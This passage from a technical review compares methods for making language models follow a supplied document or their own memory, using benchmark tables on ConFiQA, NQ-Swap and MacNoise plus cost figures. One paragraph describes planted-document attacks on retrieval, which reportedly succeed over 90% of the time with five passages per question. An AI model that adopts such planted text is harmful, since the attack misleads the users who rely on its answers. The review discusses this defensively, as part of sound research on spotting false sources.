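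The gate may not explain all of TASK's lead. CAST's gate was also accurate on held-out data, with an F1 of about 96, yet CAST barely improved on the text note in most rows. TASK's vectors also differ from CAST's because they are optimised directly for using or ignoring a note.

An operator may not need the restrain vector. In a test with 300 notes, ordinary search scored 0.782 on CounterFact because it often put irrelevant notes in the prompt. Using the relevance test to leave those notes out raised the score to 0.898. Adding the steering vectors raised it to 0.950, entirely by making the model use relevant notes more often.

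The relevance test looks for the note's subject in the question, but a question that requires several facts may not name that subject. On such questions, the two vectors lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy from 69.0% to 62.2%, while the adopt vector alone left it about the same. In a test on long conversations, filtering by subject gave 39 correct answers out of 128, compared with 96 for ordinary search. Zhao and Wu therefore used a test based on meaning for another set of conversations, where the gains were small.

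### What could show that a document is false

A relevance test cannot detect that a document on the right subject is false. Zhao and Wu warn that their method also makes a model adopt wrong notes more reliably. Conflict probes don't solve this either, since they detect disagreement without showing which source is wrong.

A simple calculation shows what else a system needs to know. Suppose that documents of some kind are right with probability d, and the model's memory is right with probability m on similar questions. If their errors are independent and exactly one of them is right, the probability that it is the document is

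d(1 − m) / [d(1 − m) + m(1 − d)]

With d = 0.9 and m = 0.7, the probability that the document is right is 79%, so the system should follow it. With the same documents and m = 0.98, the probability is 16%, so the system should keep the memorised answer, even though the disagreement may look identical.

The model can provide some evidence about m by answering several times without the document, as in SPARK's training data. A stable answer is more likely to be right. Jeripity Venkata found that Llama 4 Maverick followed false sentences 83.0% of the time when its original answer was wrong and 56.6% when it was right, but the other four models showed no significant difference. Fame is a weaker guide when facts change, because a model may have seen the previous head of Starbucks named thousands of times, which makes the outdated answer stable.

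Activations may contain some further evidence about whether to trust the document. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on SPARK's gate values to distinguish cases where the model's memory was wrong and the document was right from cases where the reverse was true. Its AUC was 0.707, where 0.5 is chance. The signal is real but too weak to rely on alone, and it may mostly reflect the documents' relevance, given how the researchers chose them.

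Other tests of steering toward memory use false documents. JuICE restored most true answers after a false paragraph, and the signed direction from Lou and colleagues increased memorised answers on several sets of altered passages. In both cases, the researchers chose to steer toward memory because they knew the passage was false. These experiments show that a model can recover a memorised answer, but they don't show that a system could identify when to do so.

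The usual conflict benchmarks reward the document's answer even when it is false, so they would penalise a system that correctly rejected a false document. A better test would mix true, false and irrelevant documents, include questions that the model gets wrong from memory, and score every answer against the truth.

Planted documents are harder still, because an attacker can choose which questions to target and write plausible text. *TRIS* (2026), a paper on defences, cites an attack that succeeded more than 90% of the time with five planted passages per question. Counting agreeing passages would not help if the same person wrote all five. The operator may have better evidence outside the text, such as who published a page, when it appeared and whether an independent source confirms it. For the Starbucks question, a dated announcement on the company's site is better evidence than anything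 in the model's activations.

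## Steering, decoding, prompting and fine-tuning on the same tests

An operator who wants a model to follow a supplied document over its own memory needs to know which method achieves this most often. Scores from separate papers aren't comparable, because their models, prompts and matching rules differ. Two studies from 2026 ran several methods on the same questions. Anand and colleagues compared ContextFocus, their steering vector, with a prompt, a decoding method and a fine-tuned model. Lou and colleagues compared their own steering direction with eight earlier methods, including ContextFocus, and found a much smaller gain from ContextFocus than Anand and colleagues did.

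### Four methods on ConFiQA

Anand and colleagues ran their tests on 1,500 questions from each part of ConFiQA: single facts (QA), chains with one altered fact (MR) and chains with every fact altered (MC). They used COIECD as the example of decoding and Context-DPO as the example of fine-tuning.

Each method ran separately with a plain instruction to answer from the context and with the opinion-and-instruction prompt, which the table marks "+ Bob". Each cell gives the percentage of responses with the document's answer (P_s), then the percentage with the memorised one (P_o).

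| Model and method | QA | QA + Bob | MR | MR + Bob | MC | MC + Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | | | | | | |
| Unsteered | 35.3 / 32.3 | 70.4 / 15.4 | 30.2 / 32.4 | 36.9 / 24.4 | 12.5 / 17.2 | 30.0 / 18.5 |
| COIECD | 35.5 / 32.6 | 69.7 / 14.3 | 34.1 / 29.0 | 41.9 / 24.7 | 14.8 / 19.8 | 36.6 / 17.5 |
| Context-DPO | 58.4 / 18.6 | 81.1 / 8.9 | 57.5 / 21.3 | 59.8 / 20.7 | 46.3 / 17.2 | 59.1 / 17.3 |
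| ContextFocus | 70.9 / 9.3 | 77.5 / 7.6 | 54.5 / 16.1 | 48.9 / 14.9 | 53.3 / 10.2 | 48.6 / 10.3 |
| **Mistral 7B** | | | | | | |
| Unsteered | 58.9 / 22.9 | 66.3 / 15.5 | 29.3 / 27.9 | 42.0 / 23.7 | 19.7 / 19.3 | 37.1 / 16.7 |
| COIECD | 62.1 / 21.9 | 71.0 / 13.9 | 32.9 / 29.6 | 45.0 / 22.3 | 25.9 / 18.4 | 42.5 / 16.4 |
| Context-DPO | 72.9 / 13.3 | 77.4 / 10.1 | 42.2 / 24.4 | 57.3 / 21.5 | 32.9 / 18.5 | 56.9 / 17.2 |
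| ContextFocus | 67.8 / 16.7 | 75.1 / 11.5 | 40.5 / 24.0 | 51.4 / 21.3 | 35.1 / 19.3 | 50.6 / 15.5 |
| **Llama 3.1 70B** | | | | | | |
| Unsteered | 47.3 / 36.3 | 64.0 / 21.1 | 37.1 / 33.5 | 52.1 / 24.5 | 28.8 / 22.6 | 50.6 / 20.0 |
| ContextFocus | 65.9 / 14.4 | 74.7 / 11.1 | 47.3 / 22.9 | 54.5 / 20.9 | 40.9 / 16.5 | 53.4 / 16.4 |

On single-fact questions with Llama 3.1 8B, the Bob prompt alone (70.4%) did about as well as steering alone (70.9%). On the chains, steering did much better than the prompt, scoring 54.5% against 36.9% on MR and 53.3% against 30.0% on MC.

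For the other two models, the prompt alone gave more document answers than steering alone on both kinds of chain. Mistral's differences are under 2 points and could easily be chance, since two independent samples of 1,500 questions can differ by about 3.5 points by chance. The 70B model's differences of 4.8 and 9.7 points are too large to attribute to chance. On other behaviours, such as working a given concept into a reply, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that prompting beat every steering method tested and that fine-tuning came second.

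Adding steering to the Bob prompt produced more answers that followed the document than the prompt alone in all nine comparisons. The gain was 7 to 19 points in the two smaller models. In the 70B model, it was 10.7 points on single facts but only 2.4 and 2.8 on the chains.

With Llama 3.1 8B, however, adding the Bob prompt to steering lowered P_s by 5.5 points on MR and 4.7 on MC. The share of memorised answers hardly changed, so most of the lost answers became replies that matched neither source. The same thing happened when Anand and colleagues raised the vector's multiplier from 2 to 3. The prompt and the vector push in the same direction and together may push this model too far, so a multiplier below 2 might work better with that prompt.

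With the Bob prompt, Context-DPO gave the most document answers in all six comparisons on the smaller models, beating steering by 2.3 to 10.9 points. Without the prompt, Context-DPO and steering each led in three. But steering gave fewer memorised answers than Context-DPO in five of the six comparisons with the prompt. Steering is therefore better suited to an operator who mainly wants to avoid outdated answers than to one who needs the document's answer as often as possible.

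COIECD's small gains are weak evidence against decoding methods in general. COIECD rarely intervenes at its original strength, and Lee and colleagues got much larger gains from plain context-aware decoding, which this comparison leaves out. With Mistral, COIECD combined with the Bob prompt also beat steering alone on all three parts, and COIECD needs no access to activations.

For every question in this table, the model is supposed to follow the passage. The scores therefore don't measure errors on ordinary passages. They also don't measure susceptibility to irrelevant context, which *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) found to be greater in steered models.

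### Training data and answer length

Context-DPO had one clear advantage in this comparison because it trained on 13,500 ConFiQA items created by the same process as the test items, though the two sets did not overlap. The steering vector came from NQ-Swap, which has different questions and alters passages differently.

Yet the NQ-Swap vector did better on all three parts of ConFiQA than one that Anand and colleagues built from ConFiQA itself. These are the percentages of document answers for Llama 3.1 8B without the Bob prompt:

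| Method and source of its examples | QA | MR | MC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, NQ-Swap | 70.9 | 54.5 | 53.3 |
| Steering, ConFiQA | 55.2 | 43.5 | 25.6 |
| Context-DPO, ConFiQA | 58.4 | 57.5 | 46.3 |

When both methods used ConFiQA, fine-tuning did better on all three parts, by more than 20 points on the last. Steering's good results on this benchmark therefore depend on using NQ-Swap as the source, unless the two steering experiments also differed in some other setting. The comparison lacks a test of Context-DPO on NQ-Swap under the same prompts. Context-DPO's training probably transfers to NQ-Swap, since Bi and colleagues reported large gains on similar passages.

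The re-run of Context-DPO also matched the original results for one model but not the other. Averaged over the three parts, Context-DPO raised P_s by 28.1 points in Llama 3.1 8B, close to the 28.4 points Bi and colleagues found with Llama 3 8B. In Mistral, the average gain was 13.4 points, compared with 33.0 in the original paper.

The two papers used different versions of Mistral, and the newer version already followed the document more often before training. It therefore had less room to improve on single facts. Its higher starting scores explain little of the difference on the chains, where they were only 6 to 8 points higher.

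The prompt may also have lowered the fine-tuned model's score. Context-DPO trains a model to state each step of a chain in its own sentence, whereas Anand and colleagues asked for one sentence. But this limit can't be the whole explanation, because the Bob prompt had it too and still raised the fine-tuned Mistral's score on MC from 32.9% to 56.9%.

Answer length also complicates the comparison, because steered answers from Llama 3.1 8B averaged 15.6 tokens, half the length of unsteered ones. When a passage called the basketball player Kyle Korver a center, the unsteered model objected that he is a shooting guard, while the steered model replied, "Kyle Korver is a skilled center."

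The scoring rule gives no credit to replies that reject the document's answer, so a method that removes these objections will score better. On chains, short answers may do worse because they leave less room to work through the steps. Steering shortened Mistral's answers only from 27.1 to 24.9 tokens and raised its P_s by an average of 11.8 points, compared with 33.6 for Llama. Two models are too few to show that length caused the difference.

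A second comparison on ConFiQA shows how much the scoring rule can matter. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026) compared a different steering method with DPO on 2,048 questions per model. The table shows the difference in percentage points between the method in the first column and DPO alone, with 95% intervals in parentheses. Positive numbers mean that method did better.

| Method | Llama, document answers | Llama, exact match | Qwen, document answers | Qwen, exact match |
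|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering at every token | −7.0 (−8.7 to −5.3) | −44.0 (−46.2 to −41.9) | +3.7 (2.1 to 5.3) | +12.5 (10.8 to 14.0) |
| DPO and steering together | 0.0 (−0.9 to 0.9) | +4.0 (2.3 to 5.7) | +10.0 (8.4 to 11.6) | +36.0 (33.9 to 38.1) |

Steering scored higher than DPO on Qwen but lower on Llama, where the gap grew from 7 points to 44 under exact match. When the researchers steered Llama only while it processed the prompt, its exact-match score was 20.7 points above DPO's. Adding steering to a fine-tuned model raised the share of answers that followed the document by 10 points in Qwen but did not raise it in Llama.

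### Eight earlier methods in one comparison

In October 2026, Lou and colleagues published a broader comparison, testing four chat models on NQ-Swap and MacNoise. It includes ContextFocus, two methods that edit attention heads (PH3 and JuICE), two that change token scores (CSKS and CK-PLUG), SpARE's feature edits, and the single direction from Minder and colleagues, listed as CCS. The eighth method, IRCAN, reweights individual neurons that respond to the context and appears only in the second table below.

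The first table gives the percentage of answers that contained only the document's answer when each method steered toward the document.

| Test and model | Unsteered | ContextFocus | CCS | CSKS | CK-PLUG | PH3 | JuICE | SpARE | Lou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap, Llama 3.1 8B | 49.4 | 56.8 | 52.3 | 57.2 | 53.4 | 52.4 | 54.5 | 52.7 | 55.5 |
| NQ-Swap, Qwen3 8B | 36.7 | 42.3 | 46.1 | 49.7 | 55.2 | 51.5 | 48.4 | 54.4 | 56.0 |
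| NQ-Swap, Gemma 2 9B | 52.6 | 58.1 | 60.7 | 62.9 | 64.3 | 54.3 | 66.9 | 68.3 | 65.4 |
| NQ-Swap, Mistral 7B | 45.8 | 51.2 | 54.6 | 56.8 | 57.7 | 49.1 | 58.3 | 55.9 | 60.2 |
| MacNoise, Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3 | 31.5 | 30.1 | 32.2 | 30.9 | 28.9 | 34.0 | 30.9 | 32.8 |
| MacNoise, Qwen3 8B | 22.2 | 25.7 | 27.4 | 30.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 | 34.2 | 34.3 | 35.1 |
| MacNoise, Gemma 2 9B | 25.4 | 29.3 | 32.5 | 35.4 | 37.7 | 32.4 | 38.5 | 42.4 | 40.6 |
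| MacNoise, Mistral 7B | 23.8 | 27.1 | 28.6 | 29.7 | 30.2 | 25.7 | 30.4 | 29.2 | 31.1 |

The second table gives the percentage that contained only the memorised answer when each method steered toward memory.

| Test and model | Unsteered | ContextFocus | CCS | CSKS | CK-PLUG | PH3 | IRCAN | JuICE | SpARE | Lou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap, Llama 3.1 8B | 33.7 | 44.6 | 53.5 | 52.4 | 54.5 | 48.3 | 49.5 | 53.4 | 58.7 | 56.8 |
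| NQ-Swap, Qwen3 8B | 46.5 | 49.1 | 50.8 | 51.7 | 52.9 | 47.8 | 51.4 | 53.3 | 49.2 | 54.6 |
| NQ-Swap, Gemma 2 9B | 32.8 | 45.2 | 58.6 | 66.3 | 74.7 | 61.5 | 59.3 | 78.4 | 77.3 | 80.9 |
| NQ-Swap, Mistral 7B | 42.2 | 47.7 | 52.1 | 54.3 | 56.2 | 49.5 | 50.8 | 57.1 | 55.4 | 59.0 |
| MacNoise, Llama 3.1 8B | 46.1 | 50.2 | 55.2 | 53.7 | 55.7 | 49.5 | 50.0 | 53.2 | 59.5 | 57.5 |
| MacNoise, Qwen3 8B | 50.8 | 52.5 | 53.1 | 53.8 | 53.4 | 51.7 | 52.4 | 56.1 | 52.3 | 54.5 |
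| MacNoise, Gemma 2 9B | 45.5 | 51.3 | 59.4 | 63.6 | 69.5 | 54.7 | 63.2 | 74.2 | 72.3 | 76.9 |
| MacNoise, Mistral 7B | 50.3 | 54.2 | 56.8 | 58.4 | 59.7 | 52.6 | 53.9 | 60.5 | 57.6 | 61.6 |

The method from Lou and colleagues leads in nine of the sixteen rows. Their paper bolds the method's 55.5% for Llama 3.1 8B on NQ-Swap as the best result, but ContextFocus and CSKS both scored higher.

On NQ-Swap, steering toward the document with a simple difference between two averages scored 59.3% on average across the four models. SpARE averaged 57.8%, CK-PLUG 57.7% and JuICE 57.0%, compared with 46.1% without steering. The differences between the four methods are too small to rank them. The test set is 15% of the dataset, at most about 600 questions, and random variation alone can move a score on that many questions by 4 points. The comparison does suggest that the simple difference can compete with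 methods that need sparse autoencoders or extra models.

For the memory results, deleting the passage is again the baseline to beat, and it should restore nearly every memorised answer here. The best method in the second table reached 80.9%. ContextFocus is meant only to favour the document, so its low scores in this table are weak evidence of how well it does that.

These tables include neither an instruction to use the document nor a model fine-tuned for faithfulness, so they can't show whether any of the interventions is worth the extra effort compared with adding that instruction to the prompt.

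Lou and colleagues also ran three of the earlier methods on their broader benchmarks. The next table shows scores, averaged over the four models, on two tests of retrieval (RGB and CRAG), one of long conversations (LongMemEval) and one of rule following (IFEval).

| Method | RGB | CRAG | LongMemEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 71.5 | 26.3 | 42.1 | 30.7 |
| ContextFocus | 75.0 | 26.7 | 42.3 | 30.3 |
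| JuICE | 70.6 | 25.0 | 41.1 | 28.9 |
| CK-PLUG | 77.1 | 27.2 | 44.0 | 31.5 |
| Lou and colleagues | 83.8 | 28.0 | 43.8 | 32.8 |

The large differences are on RGB, where following a false passage earns points. On CRAG, the best and worst scores are only 3 points apart. JuICE did well on single-fact conflicts but lowered the score in 23 of the 28 model-benchmark combinations in the full experiment. On LongMemEval, CK-PLUG slightly outscored the method from Lou and colleagues, although the paper again prints the Lou method's scores in bold for all four models.

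### Why ContextFocus gained less in the second study

On NQ-Swap with Llama 3.1 8B, ContextFocus raised the share of answers that followed the document by 19.9 points in its own paper and by 7.4 points in the paper from Lou and colleagues. The test was somewhat harder in the second study, but the starting scores differed by only about 6 points (55.5% and 49.4%). ContextFocus achieved about 45% of the possible improvement in the first study and 15% in the second.

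Some of the difference probably comes from the questions, because Lou and colleagues tested only facts the model already knew, while Anand and colleagues did not filter their questions this way. Without steering, Lou and colleagues' model also gave more memorised answers (33.7% compared with 22.8%).

The prompts also differed. Anand and colleagues included an instruction to use the context both in the prompts they used to build their vector and in their test prompts. Lou and colleagues gave the model only the passage and the question. If the vector works partly by strengthening an instruction already in the prompt, it would have less effect without one.

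Longer replies may also have lowered Lou and colleagues' scores, since they allowed up to 200 tokens, whereas Anand and colleagues asked for one sentence. A reply that contained both answers counted for neither source. In one example, the model answered "Dido" from the passage and then added that the song is actually by Billy Idol. In a sample of 100 outputs from ParaConflict, another of Lou and colleagues' tests, string matching found both answers in 34. A language model that checked the sample without seeing those labels counted 30, so the string matching seems fairly accurate.

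The remaining explanation is how Lou and colleagues ran ContextFocus. Their appendix describes the layers, hardware and decoding settings for their own experiments, but not the layer, strength or token positions they used for the eight earlier methods. These choices can matter more than the choice of method. When they applied their own vector at a different token, Llama's share of memorised answers on NQ-Swap rose by 8.8 points, from 56.8% to 65.6%, while 5.3 points separate the five best methods on that test.

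The tables also cite the wrong papers for three methods. They swap the citations for PH3 and JuICE, and they cite the SpARE paper for CK-PLUG. The method names are probably right, because JuICE outscores PH3 here, as it did in Li and colleagues' experiments, but the errors make it harder to be sure which method produced which scores.

Like ContextFocus, SpARE did worse in this study than in earlier work. It raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on NQ-Swap by 3.3 points, whereas Zhang and colleagues, who developed KPI, found that it corrected 48.8% of the same model's failures on that dataset. Correcting the same share of memorised answers in this study would have raised the score by about 16 points, unless steering also spoiled answers that were already right. SpARE's own paper reports even larger gains on Llama 3 8B.

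Zhang and colleagues documented their baselines more fully. They tried fifteen strengths for context-aware decoding, reported the best result from five sets of worked examples, and used SpARE's published settings where these existed. But they still tuned the competing methods themselves, as the developers did in the TASK comparison, and developers have less reason to keep searching for better settings for someone else's method. In a stronger test, an independent group would give every method the same number of tuning runs on the same development questions.

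### What each method costs

The ContextFocus paper also measured how long each method takes to prepare and to answer. The table lists these times with the number of examples and the access each method needs. Preparation times are for A100 processors, and answer times are averages over the three parts of ConFiQA.

| Method | Examples | Preparation | Llama 3.1 8B: seconds per answer | Llama: tokens | Mistral 7B: seconds per answer | Mistral: tokens | Access needed |
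|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | None | None | 1.91 | 31.2 | 1.16 | 27.1 | Text |
| COIECD | None | None | 5.00 | 36.1 | 4.25 | 27.8 | Logits |
| Context-DPO | 13,500 | 5.6 hours | 1.80 | 28.1 | 2.07 | 33.1 | Weights |
| ContextFocus | 1,501 | 13 minutes | 1.25 | 15.6 | 1.18 | 24.9 | Activations |

ContextFocus needed about one ninth as many examples as Context-DPO and one twenty-fifth of the preparation time. Most of the time saving comes from using fewer examples. When both methods used 13,500 examples, building the ContextFocus vector took 2.0 hours and fine-tuning with Context-DPO took 5.6. Anand and colleagues did not test how well Context-DPO works with only 1,500 examples, so the minimum data and time it needs are unknown.

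The 13 minutes also appear to leave out the search for the best layer. For Llama 3.1 8B, that search required 6,400 answers, 200 with the vector at each of 32 layers. Generating them one at a time, at 1.25 seconds each, would take about 2.2 hours. Batching would shorten this, but the search could still take longer than building the vector.

The steered Llama finished sooner than the unsteered model because it generated fewer tokens, but it was about 30% slower per token. Adding one vector takes very little arithmetic, so the extra time may come from the software or from fixed overhead spread over fewer tokens. The fine-tuned Mistral was 46% slower per token than the original, even though DPO adds no computation when the model generates an answer. Small differences in these timings are therefore a poor basis for choosing a method.

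COIECD's extra running time is easier to explain, because the version that Anand and colleagues ran made three passes to produce each answer. It took 2.6 times as long as ordinary decoding on Llama and 3.7 times as long on Mistral. A more efficient implementation could reduce this, since the calculation needs only two predictions per token.

Many operators will be unable to use most of these methods, regardless of cost, because prompting is the only one available for every closed model. An operator who hosts an open model can use all four, and can try prompting first without preparing any examples.
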